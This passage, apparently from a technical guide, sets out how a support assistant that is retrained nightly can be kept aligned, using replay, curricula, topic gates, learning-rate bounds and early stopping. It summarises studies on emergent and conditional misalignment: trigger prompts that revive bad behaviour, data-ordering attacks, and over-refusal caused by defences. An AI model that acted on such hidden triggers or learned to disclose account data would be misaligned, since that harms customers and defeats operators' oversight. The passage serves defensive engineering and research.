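The loss is high when a model gives the answer a low probability. If the original model's loss on an answer is 1.0 and the average for several deliberately misaligned models is 1.5, the score is (1.5 − 1.0) / 1.0 = 0.5. The formula also adds a small constant to the denominator so that unusually low losses don't dominate. A high score means the misaligned models give the answer a lower probability than the original model does, so learning such answers should pull a model away from misalignment. The team removed refusals from the selection because they led to more incoherent answers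 to general questions.

The misalignment rates in this table are averages over the four harmful datasets. The other columns show the share of correct answers after learning the harmless tasks.

| Defence | Misaligned, 7B | Misaligned, 32B | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 30.3% | 30.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 2.8% | 0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
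| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 0.6% | 34.9% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 4.5% | 34.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Random replay | 2.2% | 5.2% | 28.5% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Selected replay | 1.0% | 4.5% | 36.1% | 40.3% | not reported |

A further method, which penalises changes in the model's activations, had almost no effect on misalignment.

Steering was the best defence against misalignment and did no harm in the first two learning tasks, but it failed with reinforcement learning. The maths model got 66.3% of the problems right before training and 38.3% afterwards. With weaker steering, it got 66.0% right after training, so it learned nothing. This is a serious drawback for the support assistant, which also learns from scores.

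The KL penalty completely blocked the model from learning the swapped arithmetic, but not from learning Faroese. It may interfere mainly with tasks that contradict what the model already does. In that case, the assistant could still learn about a new product but might struggle to learn that an old policy had been reversed.

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected replay is the best method overall. Their reasoning suits a company that sells fine-tuning to others, because they counted it as a fault if a defence stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. With selected replay, the 7B model still gave misaligned answers to 21.7% of legal questions, compared with 22.7% without any defence and 3.9% with steering. The support company does not want to preserve bad habits. Replay can keep a bad habit from spreading to other subjects but leave the habit itself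 in place, so the company has to screen it out of the training data.

The larger model also needed more replay. With a 20% share of selected examples, its average misalignment fell from 4.5% to 0.8%. The choice of examples matters more at that share. In the 7B model, 20% random replay raised the proportion of incoherent answers from about 18% to 30%, while selected replay lowered it to about 13%. Having the original model write the replay answers also helped. In the 32B model, at a 5% share, it cut incoherent answers from 7.4% with ordinary random replay to 1.8%, with about the same misalignment.

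Some of these differences are small, and each misalignment figure comes from a single training run on one family of models. The large contrasts, such as the failure of steering in reinforcement learning, which the team repeated three times, deserve more weight than the ranking of methods that differ by a point or two.

### Misalignment that returns in familiar contexts

Tests that use general questions may also miss misalignment that appears when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code format similar to the training data. In another test, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients.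 The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

In models that had learned to write insecure code, neither later training on 10,000 harmless examples nor inoculation prompting removed the misalignment. Instructions similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring it back, even if they meant the opposite. If the support company trains with "Promise refunds freely" and its live instructions contain "Never promise refunds", the live instruction might make the system promise refunds freely again. On-policy training data reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

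*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revive the behaviour more strongly when they produce activations close to those of the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts a trigger's strength better than similar wording does. The support company should at least test the assistant with the exact instructions it uses in service and with questions that resemble the training conversations.

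### A replay share for the support assistant

The support company sets replay at 10% of each night's data, mixing 500 replayed examples with 4,500 new conversations. Results from Kaczér and colleagues' larger model suggest that 5% may be too little, and *GR-SAP* suggests that far more than 10% can backfire. Neither study tested a support assistant, so the company also tries 5% and 20% during the four-week trial before launch.

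| Replay examples | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified callers asking for account data | 200 | Keep the refusals. A random 4,500 conversations would contain only four or five such attempts. |
| Verified customers asking for the same data | 200 | Keep the assistant from refusing everyone. |
| General conversations, selected by the loss score | 100 | Keep any bad habit from spreading. |

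Version 1 writes the answers, and a member of staff removes any that are wrong. When version 1 refuses a request, it tells the caller that they have not passed verification and explains how to pass it, because the assistant would probably stop refusing sooner if it learned from a stock apology. Where the training software allows it, the assistant learns from version 1's output probabilities as well as its text. None of the 200 attempts may also appear in the nightly disclosure test.

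The plan's nightly tests cover disclosures and product questions, but not whether the assistant wrongly turns away verified customers. Before starting replay, the company should add a test with 500 verified customers and limit how many the assistant may refuse.

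## Ordering the data in stages

With replay settled, the support company has 5,000 examples for the night. It still has to decide how to order them for the assistant and when to add conversations on a new subject.

### Why order matters

A running average is enough to show the effect. The average starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new value:

new average = old average + 0.1 × (new value − old average)

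This is a learning step with a learning rate of 0.1, where the error is half the squared gap between the average and the new value. Suppose the data is fifty 1s and fifty 0s.

If the 1s come first, they raise the average to 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.995. Each 0 then cuts the average by 10%, so fifty of them bring it down to about 0.005. If the 0s come first, they leave the average at 0, and the 1s then raise it to about 0.995. If the values alternate, starting with a 1, the average ends near 0.47. In every case, the last ten values carry 65% of the weight.

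A lower learning rate narrows the gap but doesn't close it. At a rate of 0.01, the result is 0.24 with the 1s first and 0.40 with them last. A falling rate can remove the gap. If the rate is 1 for the first value, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, the result is exactly 0.5 in any order, because the steps shrink just fast enough to cancel the advantage of coming last.

### Scores and pacing rules

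*On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (2019) defines a curriculum as a score that ranks the examples and a pacing rule that sets when the model moves on to later ones. The score usually measures difficulty. An operator can also rank examples by trust, putting staff corrections before conversations from new accounts, or by risk, starting with subjects where a mistake would do little damage.

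In a fixed curriculum, the engineers settle both parts before training:

1. Score every example and sort the examples from lowest to highest.
2. At step t, draw the training examples at random from the g(t) lowest-scoring ones.
3. Increase g(t) until it covers the whole set.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, describe the pace with two numbers, the share b of the data that is available at the start and the fraction a of training after which all of it is available. For a steady increase over T steps with N examples, the rule up to that point is:

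g(t) = N × (b + (1 − b) × t / (a × T))

With 5,000 examples, b = 0.2 and a = 0.8, the model starts with the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples, has 3,500 to draw from halfway through, and has all 5,000 after 80% of training.

A self-paced curriculum uses the model's own progress instead:

1. Measure the current model's loss on every example.
2. Train only on the examples whose loss is below a threshold.
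3. Raise the threshold, measure the losses again with the changed model, and repeat until every example is in use.

This version is a poor way to control a learner because it adapts to the learner. If the support assistant has begun to disclose account data, conversations with disclosures will have a low loss and enter training early, while the refusals that could correct the fault will enter later.

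In a teacher-driven curriculum, the decisions come from outside the learner:

1. A teacher scores the examples. The teacher can be a person, a program or another model. In *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (2018), it is another trained classifier.
2. The learner trains on the group of examples that the teacher selects.
3. The teacher tests the learner and decides whether it moves on, repeats the group or goes back.

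The teacher's judgement doesn't shift when the learner's behaviour does, so this version suits an operator who wants control.

### Whether a curriculum speeds up learning

Most experiments on curricula measure how fast a model learns or how accurate it becomes, and their results are mixed. Few test whether people can control what a model learns by ordering its data.

In *Curriculum Learning* (2009), Bengio, Louradour and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. The curriculum started with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, which vary less, and then switched to the full range of shapes. The network made the fewest errors when it spent half of the 256 permitted passes through the data on the easy shapes.

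The curriculum had also given the network more examples in total. To check whether that explained the gain, the team trained another network on both sets mixed from the start. It still did significantly worse than the network trained with the curriculum. A separate test suggested why easy examples might help. A simple classifier trained without the misleading examples made errors on 16.3% of new cases, compared with 17.1% for one trained on every example.

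Wu and colleagues later trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test how general the benefit was. They tried 180 pacing rules with the easy examples first, with the hard examples first, and in random order. The random order served as a control because the training set still grew over time, but examples were added regardless of difficulty.

The best of 180 attempts will look good partly through luck, so the team compared it with the best of 180 groups of ordinary training runs. With 35,200 training steps, no order significantly improved on ordinary training. Starting with easy examples, but not with hard ones, helped when the team cut training to 1,760 or 352 steps, or when many of the labels were wrong.

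In language models, a curriculum has shown some benefit during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained over 200 models and compared six measures of difficulty. In some runs, they used a curriculum as a warm-up before training on shuffled text. They reported that a warm-up ordered by reading ease gave 1.5% higher accuracy and reached the ordinary model's best result in 40% fewer steps. A warm-up ordered by length gave 2.2% higher accuracy and needed 20.7% fewer steps.

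The benefit is harder to find when a capable model trains further on a particular skill. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) used generated logic puzzles and arithmetic problems, whose difficulty could be set exactly. Models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters trained on the easier levels and were tested on harder ones, with the same number of updates for every order. No curriculum consistently helped, in either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For example, Llama3.2-1B solved 3% of arithmetic problems with eleven or more steps before reinforcement learning, 27% after training in random order, and 28% after training from easy to hard.

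*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports the opposite, with gains especially on hard problems. It attributes them to the frequent rewards models get on easy problems, which give them something to learn from, although too much time on easy problems makes the models worse at hard ones. The two studies may disagree because the Llama model in Mordig and colleagues' study could already solve 39% of the hardest arithmetic problems in its training set before any training, so it probably needed an easy start less.

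Engineers can also tighten a restriction in stages without changing the data. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) gradually cut the permitted length of a model's reasoning from 256 tokens, or pieces of text, to 87. It compared schedules with the same starting and final limits. Faster tightening gave higher average accuracy than slow tightening, which did best only on the easier problem sets.

The support assistant's training is short and its ratings are noisy, and Wu and colleagues found that sorting data by difficulty helps under these conditions. But the assistant is also a capable model learning a little more, which is closer to the situation in which Mordig and colleagues found no benefit. The company shouldn't expect better answers from sorting its data this way. A stronger reason to control the order is to know which subject caused a change.

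### Order and a falling learning rate

The last examples may count most, as they would in the running average, but this depends on the learning rate at the end of training. Engineers usually lower the rate during training, so a curriculum that saves the best data for last trains on that data with the smallest steps.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of web text. They sorted the text by quality and compared a learning rate that fell almost to zero with a constant one. A constant rate leaves random fluctuations in the parameters, so they also averaged the last six checkpoints to smooth these out. The table shows average scores on eight standard tests.

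| Order of the text | Rate falls almost to zero | Constant rate with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.56 | 49.94 |
| Best text last | 50.34 | 50.95 |

These differences are small, but the model's error on unseen high-quality text showed the same pattern. Sorting clearly helped when the learning rate was constant, and it helped less the longer or more steeply the rate fell. The best result came from a compromise in which the rate fell to about a third of its peak and the team averaged the checkpoints. Sorting then gave a score 1.64% higher than random order with the usual falling rate.

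*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found that when models moved from general web text to mathematical text, the best order for the data depended on the learning rate. If the rate fell throughout this phase, the models learned the mathematics better when it entered early, mixed with web text, but if the rate was constant, they learned it best when it all came at the end, unmixed. The study covered more than 250 training runs. In all 19 of its comparisons of when to start lowering the rate, the best choice was to lower it only during the last 10–40% of the period in which the model trained on the new text.

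A smaller experiment in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) fits this. Adding carefully selected text in the last tenth of training helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but hurt slightly when it had been falling throughout.

Engineers can also measure which part of the training data influenced a model most. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tests a finished model on its own training data, in the order the model saw it. The model does best on the part that influenced it most, and with some training schedules this part comes well before the end. The researchers got the best results when they put good data there. They could also predict where this part would fall, because the usual training algorithm for language models weights its past updates much as a running average weights past values.

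These experiments all involved pretraining on far more data than the support company uses in a night, but they still give the company a reason not to put all the replayed refusals last to end each night's training on safety. If the learning rate falls almost to zero, those refusals would have the least effect. If it stays constant, they might have so much effect that the assistant turns away verified customers. The company therefore spreads them evenly through the night's data, and checks the arrangement again if it changes the learning-rate schedule.

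### How order changes safety

Studies of several rounds of fine-tuning are the most relevant evidence for an operator who wants control. The training data is often harmless, but some orderings do much more damage than others.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested replay by training models on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They also trained models without replay, using all six possible orders of the tasks. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B complied with harmful requests after each task. The original model complied with 5.8% of them.

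| Order of tasks | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, summaries, code | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Summaries, questions, code | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Questions, code, summaries | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |
| Code, questions, summaries | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Code, summaries, questions | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, questions | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |

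The final rate ranges from 19.6% to 52.1%, although every model saw the same data. Random variation between training runs explains little of this spread, because three repetitions of one order had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Mistral-7B, which already complied with 52.1% of the requests before fine-tuning, ended between 57.9% and 76.2%.

Training on the science questions raised Llama's compliance by less than five points when they came first, but by 13 or 22 points when they came last, depending on the order of the earlier tasks. A company that tested the science data on its original model would have judged it nearly harmless, even though it would have seriously damaged a model that had already learned the other tasks.

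Replay combined with distillation almost removed the effect of order. Llama then ended between 0.8% and 2.1% in all six orders, but it wrongly refused more requests, as the study found with replay generally. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports a similar result with a different remedy. After Llama-3.1-8B learned from randomly chosen examples in four successive datasets, attacks on it succeeded 7.8% of the time in one order and 15.5% in another. When the researchers instead chose examples according to their gradients, the rate was about 1% in both orders.

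Safety training also seems to fade more easily than other training. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) found that models fine-tuned on two tasks in sequence forgot more of the first task when it was a safety task than when it was a capability task, such as answering general questions. When safety training came second, the models largely kept their earlier capabilities.

Average scores can hide the effects of training order. *OrthAlign* (2025) trains models to be harmless and to be helpful in separate stages, with a method that keeps the two sets of updates from interfering with each other. The average of the two scores was 79.6% with harmlessness first and 77.3% with helpfulness first, and the study concludes that order matters little. But even with this method, the model scored higher on each goal when that goal came last. It gave harmless answers 92.7% of the time when harmlessness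 came last and 88.1% when it came first. Its helpfulness score was 71.1% when helpfulness came last and 61.9% when it came first.

The damage does not always grow from stage to stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examined checkpoints of OLMo 3, a family of open models. The base version gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in one safety test. In one branch, fine-tuning cut this to 3.0%, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it again, and reinforcement learning brought it down to 3.9%. On a second test, the rate was 4.8% after fine-tuning and 9.8% at the end. Someone who compared only the base and final versions would see a large improvement but miss the safer fine-tuned version in between.

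Training on good data last can hide an earlier fault. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues studied could return even after much longer harmless training, so passing a test after a harmless stage is weak evidence that an earlier stage did no harm.

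Much earlier, developers face a related choice about when in pretraining to add safety material. For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. The safety material included refusals and harmful web text rewritten to explain its dangers. They introduced it at the start of pretraining, after 20% or after 60%, and compared these models with one that saw only safe text.

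With ordinary text generation, the models that started getting the safety material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. After a later round of harmless maths training, those that started at about 20% did best. But a generation method that discards drafts the model itself marks as likely to be harmful worked best when the model had learned the marking from the beginning. Models that started earlier also saw more safety material, so the study can't fully separate timing from quantity. More material did not consistently make a model safer, though, which suggests that timing had some effect of its own.

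### Damage through order alone

Someone who controls the order of the training data can damage a model without adding or changing any examples. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) found that an attacker could greatly reduce a model's accuracy this way. The company's screening would not detect such an attack, because it examines each conversation separately and every conversation may be genuine.

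The basic defence is to shuffle the data. If the support company trained on conversations in the order they arrived, customers could influence the result by when they called. The company therefore finalises the night's selection first, then draws a random order that nobody outside the training system can predict. It records the number that generated the order, so an engineer can reproduce the night's training later, and limits who can change the shuffling code.

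Even if the company shuffles each night's data, a group of callers could still influence the order of training by concentrating on one subject for a week and avoiding it the next. To prevent this, the company has to decide for itself when each subject enters training.

### Gates between topics

A gate is a pacing rule that depends on test results. The model may start learning a new topic only after it has passed tests on the last one. A gate works as follows:

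1. Save a checkpoint before the new topic enters.
2. Add conversations on the new topic to the nightly data, and keep the earlier topics in it.
3. After each night, test the new topic, all earlier topics and the behaviour that must not change.
4. If the model passes often enough, a person opens the next gate. If it fails, restore the checkpoint, take the topic out and find the cause before trying again.

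Keeping the earlier topics matters as much as the tests. Bengio and colleagues' formal definition of a curriculum requires this, since an example's weight may rise over time but never fall. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models, by contrast, stopped training on each task when they moved to the next.

The evidence for gates is indirect, because the fine-tuning studies measured safety between stages but continued training whatever the result. Their findings do support testing after every stage, because safety can get worse and then partly recover. They also support testing the model that has learned all the earlier topics, because the science questions looked harmless on the original model.

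The support company ranks its topics by risk, based on how close each comes to account data. The assistant answers questions on all the topics from the first day, and the stages only determine which conversations the assistant learns from.

| Stage | Topic | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How to use the product | The answers contain no account data. |
| 2 | Faults and outages | The answers may mention a customer's settings. |
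| 3 | Invoices and payments | Verified customers are entitled to account data, so the assistant learns to give it out. |
| 4 | Lost passwords and changed contact details | Attackers often pretend to have these problems. |

Every gate uses the nightly tests and limits in the change plan, the test with verified customers, and a set of questions on the new topic. The company sets the pass mark for these questions before adding the topic. The model must pass everything on three nights in a row, and the reviewer must approve the weekly sample. The head of security then opens the next gate, or decides that the assistant should never learn from stage 4.

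The company requires passes on three nights in a row because a faulty model can pass once by luck. Suppose training on invoices raises the true disclosure rate to 0.7%, or 14 expected disclosures in 2,000 attempts. The plan allows 10, but the model would still have about a one in six chance of staying within that limit. If the company repeated the training every night and accepted the first pass, the model would have a 74% chance of passing within a week, assuming the results were independent. The chance of three passes in a row starting on any given night is only about one in 200. A model as good as version 1 would pass three times in a row about 99% of the time, so the stricter rule would add little more than two nights to its testing.

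The company reuses most of its test attempts, so the nightly results are not fully independent. It therefore adds a fresh set for the final decision at each gate.

If the model fails at stage 3, the company returns to the checkpoint from the end of stage 2 and looks at what changed. The invoice conversations are the most likely cause, since they are the only new topic. The company can search them for corrections that turned refusals into answers. If all four topics had been added together, it would have had to search all of them. But the invoice data may have caused the failure in combination with data from earlier stages, so the company should also test the invoice data on version 1. If the fault does not appear there, the earlier stages helped to cause it.

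A conversation can cover more than one topic, so sorting by topic is less tidy than it looks in the table. For example, a caller may begin with an invoice and end by asking for a new password. The company assigns each conversation to the riskiest topic it touches, and the person who reads the daily sample checks these assignments. If an automatic sorter could misplace any of the 4,500 new conversations each night, even a 2% error rate would put 90 of them in the wrong stage.

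Gates also slow the assistant's learning. With one weekly review per stage, it needs at least a month to pass all four, and customers won't wait that long for correct information about a new product. The company can put urgent facts in a document that the assistant looks up, and update the weights at the slower pace.

A gate controls which topics the assistant learns from, but not how that training affects its behavior on other topics. Training on faults and outages could make the assistant more willing to please callers in general, including those who want account data. Every gate therefore includes the disclosure test, even when the new topic is unrelated to account data.

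## Limiting the speed of change

The support company also has to decide how much one night of training may change the assistant's parameters, whichever topics the gates let in. It controls the size of the change with the learning rate, the number of training steps and a few related settings.

### What a cap guarantees

A plain gradient step, like those in the one-parameter model, moves the parameters a distance equal to the learning rate times the length of the gradient. The gradient's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5.

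A low learning rate alone does not limit how far one update can move the model's weights, because an unusual batch of examples can produce a very long gradient. Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a chosen limit to that limit, without changing its direction. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose the learning rate is 0.0001, the limit is 1 and the company trains for 500 steps a night. The furthest the model can move is:

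- in one step, 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001
- in one night, 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05
- in one year, 365 × 0.05 = 18.25

These bounds hold for any training data, even if an attacker wrote all of it. But the model reaches them only if every gradient is at the limit and every step points the same way. If the steps were independent and random, they would mostly cancel out, and the typical distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps. For the 182,500 steps in a year, it would be √182,500 × 0.0001, or about 0.043.

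Real training falls somewhere between the two. Suppose 1% of every step points in one constant direction, because ratings slightly favour giving in to callers, and the rest is random. After one night, the constant part has moved the model 0.0005 and the random part about 0.0022, so the constant part is hard to see. After 20 nights, each has moved it about 0.01. After a year, the constant part has moved it 0.18 and the random part only 0.043.

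A cap therefore slows the assistant's change but doesn't alter where it ends up. At a tenth of the learning rate, the company has about ten times as long to notice the pull.

The bound also doesn't show how much movement is dangerous. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a model's parameters and found that refusals disappeared while the model was still fairly useful. This happened at a noise level of 0.004 per parameter, which in a model with 7 billion parameters is a distance of about 335, far more than the year's 18.25. But training doesn't move parameters at random, so it may do the same damage over a much shorter distance. Among the paper's fine-tuned models, those further from the original gave more unsafe replies.

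### Why Adam needs a different bound

Engineers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant, which sets the size of the step separately for each parameter. Adam is an optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into steps. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient:

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × gradient

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × gradient²

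step = learning rate × m / √v

(The full rule also corrects the averages during the first steps and adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

Dividing by √v cancels the size of the gradient. If a parameter's gradient stays at 0.001, then m and √v are both 0.001 and the step equals the learning rate. The step is the same if the gradient stays at 0.000001. Clipping can stop one extreme batch from dominating the averages, but it no longer keeps the whole step below 0.0001.

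Each parameter can now move by about the learning rate in each step. If a LoRA adapter has 20 million parameters and each moves by 0.0001, the step has a length of √20,000,000 × 0.0001, or about 0.45. Over 500 steps in the same direction, that adds up to about 224 instead of 0.05.

A single parameter can even move slightly further than the learning rate, because m and v average over different periods. The largest possible value of m / √v is:

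(1 − β₁) / √((1 − β₂) × (1 − β₁² / β₂))

With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, this is about 7.3. It comes close to 7.3 when a parameter has had almost no gradient for a long time and then gets several large ones in a row, as might happen when a new subject enters the data. With β₂ = 0.95, it is only 1.16. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) used β₂ = 0.95 with the same learning rate (0.0001) and clipping limit (1) as the plain example, but the bound of 0.05 a night would not apply to its training.

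An engineer can restore the simple bound by clipping the finished step instead of the gradient. Every night, the support company measures the distance directly by subtracting last night's parameters from tonight's and computing the length of the difference. It does this because the method works with any optimiser.

Weight decay also changes the model, because it shrinks every trained parameter slightly at each step, whatever the data contains. At the learning rate of 0.0001 and decay of 0.1 in *Follow the Gradient*, the shrinkage is 0.5% over 500 steps. If the system trained for 500 steps every night, a parameter that got no gradient would lose about 84% of its value in a year. If the company trains the whole model, decay pulls it towards zero and away from the approved version. If it trains only a LoRA adapter on top of the approved version, decay shrinks the adapter, which pulls the assistant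 back towards that version. Smith (2018), in *A disciplined approach to neural network hyper-parameters*, found that the best amount of decay depends closely on the learning rate, so engineers should adjust the two together.

### Learning rates and safety

Kim and colleagues tested whether gentler training helps a model keep refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, the collection of ordinary questions and answers that Guan and colleagues also used. With ordinary settings, the model gave unsafe replies to 15.96% of harmful requests. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. The best combination cut unsafe replies to 4.62% and raised the model's usefulness score from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. When they fine-tuned on Alpaca, the best settings cut unsafe replies from 18.46% to 8.08%, but usefulness fell slightly.

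Clipping alone lowered the Dolly figure to 9.62%. It also lowered the model's score on complicated but harmless requests from 80.48% to 73.33%, so the model may have become safer partly by becoming more cautious. The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters. The team also used a crude test of safety, counting a reply as safe if it contained any phrase from a list of refusals.

A lower learning rate can also preserve abilities unrelated to safety. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and tested nine kinds of earlier ability, from coding to refusing harmful requests. Compared with the model trained at the best settings for tool use, one trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. The study also challenges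 the view that models forget mainly because they train on answers written by people or other models. With well-chosen settings, such training preserved earlier abilities about as well as an on-policy method.

Other studies also found that the learning rate matters. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the riskiest of five groups of Dolly examples. Attacks on the model succeeded 13.9% of the time at a learning rate of 0.00001, and far more often at higher rates. Guan and colleagues found that their outlying examples did more harm at rates above 0.00005.

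But a low learning rate doesn't always help. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes training that was meant to make models refuse more harmful requests but made them refuse fewer. The researchers tried rates from 0.0002 down to 0.00001, and none produced a net improvement in safety. This leaves open whether the lower rates did less damage.

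Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, raise a more basic objection. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They found no schedule that kept the model meaningfully better aligned on other questions than another schedule that taught it the advice equally well. Misalignment mostly depended on how well the model had learned its training data, regardless of the schedule.

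A low learning rate may mainly prevent side effects, which would explain these results. Learning to use tools doesn't require a model to forget how to code, so smaller updates can preserve its coding ability. But when a model is trained on reckless advice, the harmful behavior is what it is learning, and a lower rate only means that it has learned less of it by the time training ends, so the company can't rely on a low rate to make up for poor screening.

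Changing the learning rate may also weaken other safeguards. *AsFT* (2025) tested two defences that rely on added safety data and found that they worked only within a narrow range of learning rates. The support company's replay examples are a defence of this kind, so the company should retest the replay share whenever it changes the rate.

### Steps, batch size and averaging

The number of steps is the number of examples times the number of passes, divided by the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each step. With 5,000 examples, one pass and batches of 10, the assistant takes 500 steps. With batches of 50, it takes 100, and the nightly bound for plain gradient steps falls from 0.05 to 0.01. Larger batches also average out more of the noise in each gradient.

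A company should choose the batch size and the learning rate together. Kim and colleagues found that larger batches protected refusals, while Joshi and colleagues got good results with smaller ones, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Joshi and colleagues lowered the batch size and the learning rate together and always trained for two passes. At a low rate, a model needs many small steps to learn the task at all, which smaller batches provide when the number of passes is fixed. Kim and colleagues were warning against small batches at a high rate, where each step is both large and noisy.

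Evidence on the number of passes is also mixed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites one study in which harmful answers fell slightly between one pass and five, and another in which they generally increased with more passes. Kim and colleagues offer a partial explanation. At a high learning rate, the damage happens early and later passes change little, but at a lower rate, their model's unsafe replies fell from 15.56% to 8.56% as training continued. Longer training can also defeat a safeguard. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a constraint inside the model held back emergent misalignment during one pass, but the misalignment returned when training continued.

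Averaging the weights over time reduces the noise without shortening the steps. The training software keeps a second copy of the parameters and updates it after every step:

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current parameters

The company would release a moving average of the parameters instead of the latest ones. If the parameters move steadily in one direction for 500 steps, the average moves 80% as far with a decay rate of η = 0.99, and only 21% as far with η = 0.999. Averaging largely cancels out random movements, but it only delays a steady change in one direction.

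*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) found that averaging the model's weights was the most reliable of several ways to steady training. Averaging could also replace a falling learning rate, but it tended to fail if the average was updated too rarely. The right value of η, the fraction of the old average kept at each update, depends on the batch size. According to *How to Scale Your EMA* (2023), an engineer who makes batches four times as large should raise η to the fourth power, so that 0.99 becomes about 0.96.

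Kim and colleagues report that averaging cut unsafe replies after training on Dolly to 2.70%, against 4.62% for the best combination of learning rate, batch size and passes, but usefulness was also lower (4.33 against 4.89). Their formula doesn't explain the drop in unsafe replies. With their setting of η = 0.25, the original model's share of the average falls below one in a million after ten steps. If training continued from the averaged parameters instead, the formula would only shorten each step by a quarter. Their code may mix in the original model in some other way. The support company should reproduce the effect on its own assistant before relying on it.

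### Early stopping

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether early stopping prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and trained matching copies on secure code. For the open models, they used two random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples, and they saved checkpoints along the way.

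In the test for misalignment, every model completed each of 240 unfinished sentences three times. One sentence began with somebody betraying the speaker's trust. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. A model counted as misaligned if its scores were significantly worse than those of the copy trained on secure code.

GPT-4o became misaligned, as in the original experiment. Only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so with both seeds, and three others did with one seed. For these seven open-model runs, the table shows the last checkpoint without significant misalignment and how much of the insecure-code task the model had learned by then.

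| Model | Last safe step, out of 40 | Task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. The step at which it was safe to stop varied widely, even between two runs of the same model, so an operator can't reuse a step count from another run and has to test the checkpoints.

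OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein tried a lower learning rate for GPT-4o. A rate of 0.03 times the default shrank the misalignment gap between the insecure and secure copies from 2.38 points to 0.56, a 76.5% reduction, and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, so a better one may exist.

The method failed on reckless medical advice. All twelve open models became misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint at 90% or more of its progress. Eleven models had a safe checkpoint, on average after 38.6% of their progress. The researchers measured progress here by the fall in training loss rather than by a test of the task, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with those for code, but the difference is large and fits Zhang and colleagues' finding. The test sentences and bad medical advice both concern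 harm and safety, so the model can hardly learn one without the other.

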